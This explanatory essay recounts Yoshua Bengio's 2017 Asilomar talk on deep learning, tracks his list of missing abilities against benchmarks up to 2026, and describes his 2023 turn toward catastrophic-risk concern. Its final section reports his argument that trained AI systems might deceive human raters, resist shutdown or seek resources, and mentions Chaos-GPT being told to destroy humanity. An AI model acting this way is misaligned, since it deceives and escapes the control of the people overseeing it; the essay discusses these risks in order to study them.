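# Yoshua Bengio's 2017 talk "Creating Human-Level AI" and his later change of view

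## The talk of January 2017 and its case for deep learning

Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist and one of the people most responsible for deep learning, the method behind nearly all current artificial intelligence. He is a professor at the Université de Montréal, founded the research institute Mila, and shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with two other researchers. On 6 January 2017 he gave a talk called "Creating Human-Level AI" at a conference in Asilomar, California. He explained why deep learning worked, listed what it still lacked, and ended by discussing machines that act in the world and must learn human values. Since 2023 he has warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, and he has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it.

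Bengio uses the phrase "human-level AI" in his slides without defining it. The term usually means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks a person can.

### The conference

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on large-scale risks from technology, held the meeting as a sequel to one in Puerto Rico in 2015. The programme in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists a workshop for the institute's grant recipients, starting on 3 January, and the conference itself, from the evening of 5 January to midday on 8 January. Many of the guests were AI researchers from universities and companies, and others were economists, lawyers and philosophers. They included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Elon Musk. In Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial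 AI*, an attendee recalls sharing a ride from the airport with a UN chemical weapons inspector, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and a pair of computer scientists, among others. The same attendee thought the event was partly a "coming-out party for AI safety research", and noticed that many of the AI researchers present were publicly sceptical of superintelligence.

Bengio spoke second among Friday's five opening keynotes, after the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and before the AI researchers Viktoriya Krakovna and Stuart Russell and the law scholar Ryan Calo. The organisers had devoted that session to progress since Puerto Rico. The session on creating human-level AI, with Bengio on the panel, was on Saturday morning, and the superintelligence debate was that afternoon. His keynote slot therefore called for a report on the state of the field, and most of his slides provide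 one.

Conference policy discouraged attendees from reporting who said what, and the organisers posted slides and videos only if the speaker agreed. Bengio's slides and video are both public, and the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) included the video among its first samples from the meeting.

### What the machines were learning, and how

A machine-learning system contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes them until the system does its task well. In a neural network, the parameters are the strengths of connections between simple units. Deep learning uses networks with many layers of these units. Each layer builds features from the layer below, such as edges from pixels and then shapes from edges. The standard training method, backpropagation, calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the network's error, then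 adjusts each one slightly to reduce the error.

What counts as an error depends on the kind of learning. In supervised learning, people label the examples with the right answers, and the system learns to reproduce those answers. In unsupervised learning, the examples have no labels, and the system learns the structure of the data. Predicting the next word of a text is a form of unsupervised learning, though researchers now usually call it self-supervised learning. In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives rewards for the results.

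Bengio (2017) opened *Creating Human-Level AI* with a list of breakthroughs: speech recognition, computer vision, machine translation, work on reasoning, attention and memory, reinforcement learning for games including Go, robotics and control, and progress with very deep networks and long-term dependencies (connections between things far apart in a sequence). He then devoted a slide to attention.

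### Attention

The idea came from *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014), which addressed a weakness in the first neural translation systems. One network, the encoder, read the source sentence and converted it into a fixed-length list of numbers, called a vector. A second network, the decoder, wrote the translation from that vector. The vector was the same size for a fifty-word sentence as for a five-word one, and translation quality dropped steeply as sentences grew longer.

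Bahdanau and colleagues kept a separate vector $h_j$ for each word of the source sentence. Before writing its $i$-th word, their decoder goes through three steps:

1. A small neural network compares the decoder's current state with each source vector $h_j$ and gives a score $e_{ij}$ for how well the two match.
2. A function called the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one: $\alpha_{ij} = \exp(e_{ij}) / \sum_k \exp(e_{ik})$.
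3. The decoder takes the weighted sum of the source vectors, $c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$, and uses it to choose the next word.

"European Economic Area" becomes "zone économique européenne" in French, so the decoder has to use the last English word to write the first French one. With invented scores of 2 for "Area", 1 for "Economic" and 0 for "European", the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that sum gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so about two thirds of the mixture comes from "Area". The decoder computes new scores for the next French word, which changes the mixture.

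The weights change smoothly with the scores, so backpropagation can train the scoring network together with the rest of the model. On his slide, Bengio contrasted this "soft" attention with a "hard" version, which picks positions at random and needs reinforcement learning to train.

Attention produced a large gain. On BLEU, an automatic measure of how closely a translation matches a human one, the system with attention scored 26.75 for English to French, compared with 17.82 for the same kind of system without it. Longer training raised the score with attention to 28.45, still below the 33.30 of Moses, a conventional system that translated phrase by phrase. The neural system beat Moses, by 36.15 to 35.63, only on sentences whose words were all in its vocabulary.

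Bengio noted on the slide that attention had already spread beyond translation, to reasoning, memory and the handling of data structures, but he listed it as one advance among several. Five months later it looked much more important. In June 2017 *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer et al., 2017) presented the Transformer, the design that large language models have used since. Most earlier translation systems were recurrent, meaning they processed a sentence one symbol at a time, so the hardware could not process all positions at once. The Transformer has no recurrence and uses attention to connect every position to every other. It also uses a simple product of two vectors in place of the small scoring network, which makes it much faster to compute. A single Transformer scored 41.8 BLEU from English to French. Google's best result of the previous year, 41.16, came from eight models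 combined and took nearly fifty times as much computation to train.

### The Google Translate result

Bengio's main example in January was that earlier Google system. He wrote that neural translation had beaten phrase-based translation on academic benchmarks, but that nobody knew whether it would work on the far larger datasets behind Google Translate. His answer was that it "makes a killing" when people judge the output.

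The evidence comes from Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*. For each of six language directions they sampled 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites. People fluent in both languages then rated three translations of each sentence, side by side, from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). The average ratings were these:

| Direction | Phrase-based system | Neural system | Human translators | Relative improvement |
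|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 87% |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 | 64% |
| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 | 58% |
| Spanish to English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 | 63% |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 83% |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 60% |

Wu and colleagues summarised this big improvement as a cut of about 60% in translation errors. The last column shows the share of the gap between the old system and the human translators that the new system closed, which isn't a count of errors. From Chinese to English, for example, the gap was 0.94 points and the new system gained 0.57 of them.

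The test was also easy. Wu and colleagues described the sentences as relatively simple and isolated, left longer passages to future work, and observed that raters did not always fully understand what they were rating. Le and Schuster (2016) warned in Google's announcement, *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale*, that the system could still drop words and mistranslate names in ways no human translator would.

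Bengio's slide contains two errors. He credited the result to a "very large model ensemble", meaning many models voting together, but Wu and colleagues used single models for these ratings and kept ensembles for the academic benchmarks. He also gave the source as "Nature, 2016", but the paper appeared as a preprint, not in that journal. He may have been thinking of a news story about it that *Nature* ran on 27 September 2016, which Scientific American reprinted as *Deep Learning Boosts Google Translate Tool*. The reporter quoted Bengio calling the results "pretty amazing". Neither error weakens his point, since passing the test with single models is, if anything, the stronger result.

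### Five ingredients

Bengio then asked why deep learning works, and answered with five things that machine learning needs on the way to AI:

1. a great deal of data;
2. very flexible models;
3. enough computing power;
4. computationally efficient inference;
5. powerful priors that can defeat the curse of dimensionality.

The slides contain little more than that, but Bengio had talked through nearly the same ones a few months earlier, in *Foundations and Challenges of Deep Learning*. He explained there that an intelligent machine must take in a huge amount of information about the world, and that examples are the way to supply it. Holding that much information takes models far larger than those of 2016, and training them takes computing power. Inference means using the model after training, and in some probabilistic models even that is too slow to do exactly. Inference was a recent addition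 to the list of ingredients, since Hinton, Bengio and LeCun (2015) had listed only the other four in *Deep Learning*.

Bengio spent most of his time on the priors. A prior is an assumption about the world that a designer builds into a learning system before it sees any data. Learning systems need priors because of the curse of dimensionality. If each pixel of an image can be black or white and there are a million pixels, there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible images. No dataset will ever cover more than a tiny fraction of them, so a system without priors has no basis for predicting anything about an image it hasn't seen.

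Older methods such as nearest neighbours and decision trees assume only that similar inputs have similar answers. They divide the space of inputs into regions and learn a separate answer for each, so the numbers of parameters and examples needed grow in proportion to the number of regions.

Bengio's alternative was compositionality, the assumption that complicated things are combinations of simpler parts, as sentences are of words. A neural network exploits this even within a single layer. If the input is a point on a flat sheet, each of three units can draw a straight line across the sheet and output which side the point is on. The three lines can divide the sheet into seven regions, but the network needs parameters for only three lines. In general, $n$ cuts can divide a $d$-dimensional space into up to $\sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{n}{i}$ regions. With $d$ fixed, that number grows like $n^d$;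 once $d$ is at least as large as $n$, it is $2^n$. For a given input size, the number of parameters grows only in proportion to $n$.

His example was a network that takes pictures of people as input and has units for features such as "wears glasses", "is female" and "is a child". If each of $n$ features needs on the order of $k$ parameters, he wrote, the network needs $O(nk)$ examples, a number that grows in proportion to $nk$. Methods that learn each region separately would need $O(n^d)$ examples, where $d$ is the number of inputs.

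As an illustration that is not on the slides, suppose pictures are described by twenty yes-or-no features. These have $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 combinations, so a method that needs an example of each combination needs over a million pictures. If the network can learn each feature separately from about 100 examples, 20 × 100 = 2,000 pictures are enough. It can then describe a child with glasses, a hat and yellow shoes even if no training picture showed that combination.

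Depth adds a second kind of composition, since each layer combines the features of the layer below into new ones. In the earlier talk, Bengio compared this to writing a program as functions that call other functions instead of as one long main routine. A network with a single hidden layer can in principle represent any function, but for some functions it needs exponentially more units than a deep network.

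### What the argument assumes

Averaged over every possible problem, deep learning is no better than any other method, a result known as "no free lunch". Bengio said in the earlier talk that deep learning works because "we are incredibly lucky" to live in a world that composition describes well. If a coin toss decided the label of each of the 1,048,576 combinations above, knowing all twenty features would not help in guessing the label of a new combination, and the only way to learn the labels would be to see every one. When a listener asked about data without compositional structure, Bengio replied that he knew of no case where neural networks worked really well on it.

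Each feature must also mean something independently of the others. Glasses, for example, must look similar enough on children and adults that examples from one group help in recognizing them on the other. That seems a safe assumption for faces, but it is less safe where the meaning of one feature changes with the others, and 2,000 pictures would then be too few.

The network then has to find the features. Bengio's evidence was an experiment from Antonio Torralba's laboratory at MIT, which Hinton and colleagues had also shown in 2015. The MIT researchers trained a network to classify pictures by type of place, such as office or beach, without labelling the objects in them. Many of its internal units still learned to detect particular objects. Six responded to different kinds of lamp and nine to people. The number of units that detected an object correlated more strongly with how useful the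 object was for telling places apart (0.84) than with how common it was (0.54). The features do emerge, but less neatly than in the glasses example, since another 115 units in the same layer did not detect objects at all.

That network still learned from labels, because people had named the place in every training picture. The arithmetic of the glasses example is also simplest if somebody has already decided which features matter and marked them in the photographs. A machine working out the useful features of the world by itself would have to do so mostly without such help. In the earlier talk Bengio called unsupervised learning the biggest challenge ahead, and at Asilomar, after making the case for deep learning, he titled his next slide "Where We Are: Still Far Away".

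## What Bengio said was missing, and how much has been supplied since

Bengio began that slide by claiming that every industrial success of deep learning relied on pure supervised learning. In an interview later that year, Voices in AI's *A conversation with Yoshua Bengio* (2017), he explained that a company that wanted to use AI needed a well-defined task and a large stock of right answers, which for translation could easily mean hundreds of millions of examples. He contrasted this with a two-year-old, who knows without being taught that a dropped ball falls and that liquids differ from solids.

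He next complained that networks "cheat" by learning superficial clues. If the animals in the training photographs usually stand in front of greenery, a network can score well by detecting greenery. It may then miss a cow on a beach, or report an animal in an empty field.

The slide's other two, more technical points were that networks were bad at learning abstractions over several time scales, which Bengio listed again later among the missing pieces, and that they relied heavily on smooth functions that backpropagation can train. Developers still train language models with backpropagation, and this reliance has been less of an obstacle than the slide implies.

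### An experiment on surface clues

Ten months after the talk, Bengio and Jason Jo, a researcher at Mila, tested the complaint about surface clues (Jo and Bengio, 2017, *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*). Convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the standard networks for images, recognised objects in new photographs extremely well, yet a change that a person would hardly notice could make them give a wrong label with high confidence. Jo and Bengio suspected that the training and test pictures shared the same superficial clues, so a network could pass the test without learning what the objects were.

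To check this, they needed pictures in which the objects stay the same and the clues change. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from coarse ones that carry broad shapes to fine ones that carry sharp edges and texture. Jo and Bengio made two altered copies of each dataset. One lacked the finest waves, which blurs the picture, and the other lacked about a tenth of the waves, chosen at random. They then trained networks on one version and tested them on all of them. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a network with 200 layers had these error rates:

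| Trained on | Original test pictures | Blurred | Randomly filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 5.22% | 23.37% | 11.26% |
| Blurred | 6.35% | 7.07% | 17.09% |
| Randomly filtered | 6.47% | 34.19% | 5.90% |
| All three | 5.37% | 7.25% | 6.30% |

The network trained on randomly filtered pictures did worst, with an error rate that rose by 28 points on blurred ones. A deeper network, with 92 layers, had almost exactly the same gap. On photographs of house numbers, the largest gap was about 8 points.

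Training on all three versions nearly closed the gap, but Jo and Bengio doubted that this solved the problem. They thought the network had probably learned to tolerate those particular alterations and that a new one might open the gap again, but they didn't try one. They offered sample pictures as evidence that people could still recognise the objects, without testing any human viewers. They altered wave patterns rather than backgrounds, so their result supports the general claim better than it supports the example of the greenery.

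Similar mistakes still occur. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents, which are language models with tools for searching the web and running programs, on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. One problem adapted a published calculation from a five-dimensional spacetime to a four-dimensional one. The agents running Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the published formulas without adapting them. The best agent, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got the problem right. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) describes a visual example in which an engineer enlarged the puzzles in ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, without changing their logic, and the models tested did much worse.

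### The generative models of 2017

Bengio hoped that unsupervised learning would reduce the need for labels, and he spent his next six slides on generative models, which learn to produce new data resembling their training data. A model that can draw a convincing bedroom, for example, must have learned something about what bedrooms contain.

He began with Boltzmann machines, an older family of models. Training one requires samples from the model, which a computer collects by a kind of random walk through possible data. As the model improves, its probability concentrates in separate peaks. The walk gets stuck in one of them, which makes the training signal unreliable.

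Autoregressive models avoid this by predicting each piece of data from the pieces before it:

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

For a sentence, $x_t$ is the $t$-th word. Each factor in the product is an ordinary prediction problem whose right answer is already in the data. Bengio noted that these models were easier to train but had no latent variables, which are unobserved quantities that a model infers to explain the data. For a photograph of a face, a latent variable might represent the angle of the head.

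He placed the frontier at two other kinds of model, which do have latent variables. A variational autoencoder (VAE) contains an encoder $q$, which maps an input $x$ to a range of likely latent values $z$, and a decoder $p$, which reconstructs $x$ from them. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}[\log p(x \mid z)] - \mathrm{KL}(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z)).$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the encoder for straying from a simple standard distribution $p(z)$, so that a random draw from that distribution decodes into something plausible. A generative adversarial network (GAN) also turns random latent values into data, but it trains two networks against each other. One generates fakes, and the other learns to tell them from real examples. Bengio's slides included pictures of bedrooms generated by GANs, but he judged that both kinds of model were hard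 to train and did not yet extract abstractions satisfactorily.

Today's language models are autoregressive, a family Bengio had credited with being easy to train but not with deep understanding. Ease of training mattered more than one would expect from the slide, because it let developers keep making the models larger. The lack of latent variables may also matter less than it seems. Nobody assigns a unit in a language model to represent a cause, but useful features can still form inside a network, as the lamp detectors did in the MIT experiment.

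### A scorecard for human-level AI

After the survey Bengio showed a slide called "What's Missing", with seven items. He later helped to write a scorecard that is useful for checking them. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they say explicitly that they mean human-level AI. They took ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of intelligence and gave each one 10 points:

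| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues chose to weight the abilities equally, and they warn that a high total could hide a crippling zero in one of them. GPT-5 is well behind the best models of late 2026, so the scores are most useful for showing which abilities came early and which lagged.

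### Learning without labels

The first item was more autonomous, unsupervised learning. In the interview, Bengio compared it to reading books and trying things out in the world, then using that to work out how to answer questions.

Learning by reading has worked extremely well. Language models learn most of what they know by predicting the next word in a vast amount of text, a principle that was already on Bengio's slides. The Transformer made it practical on a very large scale, and most of the later improvement came from larger models and more data. Learning by trying things out has progressed more slowly, and mostly in settings such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the result.

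### Causes

The second item was discovering the underlying causal factors, the things in the world that produce the data. In a photograph, these include the object, its position and the direction of the light. Bengio told Voices in AI that he wanted a "disentangled" representation, which would separate these causes. He was adding reinforcement learning to the project because a system that acts can find out what its actions change.

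Progress on this item is hard to judge. GPT-5 earned 2 of 4 points for induction (finding the rule behind a set of examples) and 0 of 1 for working out an unstated rule from feedback. Khoja and Hiscott attribute much of the shortfall to poor vision. On one visual IQ test, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher, and beat most people, when they were given text descriptions of the puzzles instead of pictures.

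In Chandra and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra failed only one problem when it had web access. Agents had to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve, which meant reasoning backwards from the data to the law. None of the five agents solved it. But one problem is weak evidence, and Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that its solution involves some play on the terms of the question.

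None of these tests checks whether a model represents each cause separately, which is what Bengio asked for. Models have become much better at reasoning about causes in words and equations, but developers achieved that without building disentangled variables into them.

### Planning for situations never seen

Bengio's third item was model-based reinforcement learning that extends to completely new situations. A system of this kind learns to predict the next state of the world from the current state and an action, $\hat{s}_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$. It can feed each prediction back into $f$ with another action to compare where different plans lead before it acts. Bengio wanted this partly so that a machine could learn about dangerous states that are rare in training data without having to cause them.

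He described a related problem in the interview. A dialogue system that has only imitated people may make a mistake that no person would make. The conversation is then unlike any in its training data, so the system has nothing to imitate.

The evidence on prediction is mixed. Khoja and Hiscott reported in October 2025 that the best models did only slightly better than chance on IntPhys 2, a Meta test in which models judge whether the events in a video are physically possible. The test covers something close to the two-year-old's knowledge that Bengio had in mind. But an agent can now write a simulator when it needs one. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered a problem in *TheoPhysEval* about fluid flow over a flat plate, where the expected method was to solve the equations of fluid motion numerically. This approach depends on someone knowing the equations, and nobody knows them for a crowded street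 or a hospital ward. The ability to write simulators came mainly from scale and training on code, but a general predictive model of the physical world may still need a new idea.

### Computing power

The fourth item, enough computing power for models that hold human-level knowledge, was by definition a matter of scale, and companies have largely supplied it. In 2017 Bengio spoke of networks with millions or hundreds of millions of parameters. Chandra and colleagues concluded from the physics test that today's leading models have memorised large parts of the literature. Many of the test's problems require detailed formulas from research papers, yet GPT-6 Astra's score fell only from 49 to 46 out of 50 without web access, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46 both with and without it. They ran each agent only once per condition, so the small differences mean little.

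Using the models also takes computing power. Astra's 50 problems cost $116 in total with web access. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that top researchers at OpenAI run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents.

### Several time scales

Bengio's fifth item was for machines to discover different time scales by themselves, such as the notes, phrases and movements that a listener follows simultaneously in a symphony. This would let them connect events very far apart. Attention solved part of this problem differently, by linking distant words directly.

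One practical measure is the length of the tasks a model can finish. The research organisation METR estimates how long a task can take a skilled person before a model's success rate drops to 50%. According to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), that length was about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024, 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026.

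Results on everyday research work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that the company's agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen reported that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models. Part of the difference from METR's figures is probably that colleagues' requests often lack the clear instructions and clear end of a benchmark task.

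Hendrycks and colleagues are sceptical of the main method for handling long tasks, putting everything relevant into the model's context, the text it can take in at once. They call this a "capability contortion" because it uses a strong working memory to make up for a missing long-term one, and they argue that it fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated experience. Attention, which was a new idea, and scale have greatly extended the range models can handle, but people still arrange much of the time structure from outside the model.

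### Language and common sense

Bengio's sixth item was "actually understanding language", which he thought would require enough knowledge of the world and would also solve language generation. His interviewer complained in 2017 that no chatbot could say whether a nickel or the sun was bigger. Bengio replied that researchers did not know how to give computers common sense, because people mostly pick it up as children and books seldom state it outright. He said computers could translate a sentence well but did badly on the school exercise of reading a text and answering questions about it.

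AI systems now have little difficulty with that exercise. GPT-4 already had full marks for common sense on the 2025 scorecard, and GPT-5 had full marks for reading and writing. The best agents solve physics problems, some of them so terse that only a specialist could understand the question. Bengio had also expected the reverse order of events. Developers trained models to generate text, and the models gained understanding in the process, at least as tests measure it. Most of this progress came from increases in scale.

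Reliability lagged behind. Khoja and Hiscott noted that GPT-5 invented answers to more than 30% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, although Anthropic's Claude models invented answers far less often.

### Learning from one example, and finding new ideas

The last item was a store of knowledge that would allow learning from a single example (one-shot learning) and produce new abstractions and explanations by "compiling" earlier observations.

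Models can learn a new word or format from one example in their context, but in 2025 they did not keep what they had learned. Both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, because training fixes a model's parameters and using it does not change them. Ou has since found, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. Ten games are far less experience than a new employee gains over months, but earlier models had barely improved at all.

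AI's success at forming new abstractions has depended heavily on the kind of problem. AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics, including Navier–Stokes, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. They have done worse in AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments.

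*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) reports two case studies. In each, agents had six days to work on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's original authors graded the result. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results. This is a small sample, but it agrees with what Chandra and colleagues have noticed in physics. In their experience, agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to an easier related problem when the first one proves too hard.

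### Missing principles, or more training

Bengio did not claim in 2017 to know whether existing ideas would be enough. He compared research to climbing in a mountain range, where the nearest peak can hide a higher one.

Khoja and Hiscott think routine engineering can solve almost all the remaining problems, including vision, prediction of the physical world and models' tendency to invent facts. They argue that only continual learning needs a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, and that nothing needs a shift as large as the Transformer. Their best evidence is the speed of improvement. On part of a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. The board-game results came later and fit their forecast.

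Others expect the remaining obstacles to be harder. Khoja and Hiscott themselves cite Yann LeCun's argument that predicting the physical world may take more fundamental advances. *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow*, in The Decoder, mentions a growing number of researchers who regard language models as a dead end and want new architectures. Jo and Bengio's doubt about their own remedy also supports this view, because if training on more varied data only teaches a network to tolerate more variation, a model could pass every existing test and still fail on something new.

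The history of the seven items supports the first view. Unsupervised learning, language and common sense all looked like problems of principle in 2017, but were mostly overcome by scale. Proponents of the "dead end" argument also have to explain how language models came to prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Their argument is strongest on causal factors and on judgement in research, where success is hard to score. A mathematical proof is either right or wrong, so a company can reward a model millions of times for finding correct ones. Nobody has an equally quick test for whether a question was worth asking. The difficulty could mean a principle is missing, or only that training without such a test is slower and more expensive. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI,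 and none met the standard it sets for its employees.

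## How his view of the danger changed

Bengio's list of missing abilities also affected how dangerous he thought AI was. He has since recalled that the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent compared with people that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. Still, he became interested in safety at Asilomar and talked about it afterwards in *Yoshua Bengio Interview* (Conn, 2017).

### What he said in 2017 and 2018

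Bengio agreed with Conn that he had thought less about AI safety before the meeting, and added that he hadn't really known the people who worked on it. He found Stuart Russell's technical proposals "pretty inspiring". Russell was worried about machines that do something other than what their makers meant, but Bengio thought the conference had paid too little attention to people who use AI unethically. A talk on military uses had alarmed him because he hadn't realised that armed forces were already choosing their words to obscure the role of AI in weapons.

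He also signed the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 short statements on research, ethics and long-term risks that came out of the conference. Principle 10 calls for highly autonomous systems whose goals and behaviour "can be assured" to align with human values. Bengio thought "assured" was too strong and would have preferred something like "we'll do our best". He said some human values are innate, so a machine may not be able to learn them from data and philosophers may not be able to spell them out. Since 2023 he has treated the lack of a guarantee as a reason not to build the most powerful systems until somebody can show that they are safe.

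Under Principle 21, people should plan for catastrophic or existential risks in proportion to their expected impact. Conn didn't ask Bengio about this principle, but Martin Ford raised the subject the following year in an interview for *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018), a book of conversations with AI researchers. Ford asked about Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's warnings that a superintelligent AI could threaten humanity. Bengio replied that he wasn't concerned. He called such scenarios "science fiction as far as I'm concerned" and said they did not fit the way researchers built AI. He was happy for some people to study the question, and he allowed that things might be different in a few decades.

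He thought these fears might distract people from more pressing problems. He told Ford about killer robots, political advertising that uses AI to manipulate voters, and biased data that reinforces discrimination. He also warned that a government could use existing technology to build a "Big Brother society" within a few years.

Ford pressed Bengio for a date for human-level AI, but Bengio said that guessing was useless "because we have no clue". He ruled out only the next few years. His Asilomar slides don't give a date either.

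### The change of mind in 2023

Bengio described his change of view in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay he posted in August 2023. He had read Russell's book *Human Compatible* before its publication in 2019. He understood its argument about losing control of superhuman machines, but still believed that AI research was on a good course. Human-level AI seemed to him "decades to centuries" away. He expected society to enjoy the benefits of AI long before then, and he assumed that the eventual machines would be too different from current ones for anyone to design safety measures yet.

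When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by how well it used language, which he had not expected. GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and was noticeably better at reasoning. Bengio had argued in his papers that deliberate reasoning would need new methods, yet OpenAI had probably changed little except the amount of computing power, training and data. He shortened his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years (2028 to 2043), with 90% confidence.

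His own research also influenced that estimate. For over two years he had been working on a training method that he hoped would give neural networks deliberate reasoning, which he thought was most of what they lacked. This was a weak basis for a forecast, because researchers often overrate their own projects. But companies released the first reasoning models only a year later, using reinforcement learning rather than his method.

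His figures are rough. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, which he had posted in June, he gave the same 5 to 20 years as a 95% interval for superhuman intelligence, and put his earlier estimate at 20 to 100 years. Both versions of the earlier estimate are reconstructions, since in 2018 he had refused to name any date.

Bengio was also a little unfair to his younger self in the essay. He wrote that he had looked the other way on misuse, and that it had never crossed his mind that some knowledge might be dangerous or that some code should not be in everyone's hands. Yet in January 2017 he had told Conn that irresponsible or malicious use was one of the greatest dangers. He hadn't considered restricting research, and his remedies then were a more equal society and an end to the race for autonomous weapons. He had also encountered the idea of loss of control before reading Russell's book, since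 he had heard Russell speak at Asilomar.

In April 2026 Bengio told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the arguments about the danger had not moved him earlier because he had been working to make AI smarter and wanted to feel good about his work. He didn't think money had much to do with it. He said that reason alone is weak against a feeling like that, and that love for his children and his grandchild, who was one year old in 2023, had finally outweighed it. The host, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that opponents could just as easily use this kind of explanation and say that worried researchers have read too much science fiction. Bengio agreed that there was no substitute for answering the arguments one by one.

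### His argument for catastrophic risk

He had tried to do that in the FAQ, a dialogue with an imaginary sceptic. He said he would really like somebody to convince him there was no need to worry.

His argument starts with computer hardware. Bengio, following Geoffrey Hinton, thinks that if researchers discovered the principles behind human intelligence and built them into a machine, it would soon be better than human, because computers can copy what they learn. Thousands of machines can study different material and then exchange trillions of parameters. People have to use language, and speech carries about 39 bits per second, so reading out a trillion 16-bit parameters would take about 13,000 years. This is a good reason to expect machines to learn from far more data than any person could, but a weaker reason to expect them to be wiser about things that data doesn't settle.

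A very capable machine is dangerous only if it also has a harmful goal or pursues a harmless one in a harmful way. A person might deliberately give it a harmful goal. In a project called Chaos-GPT, someone had already told an AI agent to destroy humanity, as a joke. Training can also produce goals that nobody chose. If developers reward a model when human raters like its answers, it may learn to convince the raters instead of telling them the truth. Staying switched on and acquiring more resources would help a system achieve almost any goal, so it could come to resist shutdown even if nobody programmed it to. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he thinks models also pick up the human drive for self-preservation from their initial training, in which they learn by imitating human writing.

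Bengio concluded in 2023 that nobody yet knew how to build a controllable AI agent. He compared the problem to writing laws for corporations, which look for loopholes and find more when they have more resources. A small mismatch between what people want and what they specify would matter more as the machine became more powerful. Switching the machine off might not be simple, because software is easy to copy and people who depend on a service may fight to keep it running.

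Companies could wait until they had solved the problem, but each one fears that its rivals won't. Bengio calls this a prisoner's dilemma. Cutting corners on safety can be rational for each company and country, even though they would all be better off if nobody did it.

He invited readers to put numbers on the risk by estimating four probabilities, on the assumption that regulation stays as it is:

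- $P_A$: within ten years, we will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- $P_B$: given A, someone will deliberately instruct it to do something catastrophic.
- $P_C$: given A, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- $P_D$: given A and either B or C, existing defences will protect us.

The approximate risk is then

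$$P_A \times \bigl(1 - (1 - P_B)(1 - P_C)\bigr) \times (1 - P_D).$$

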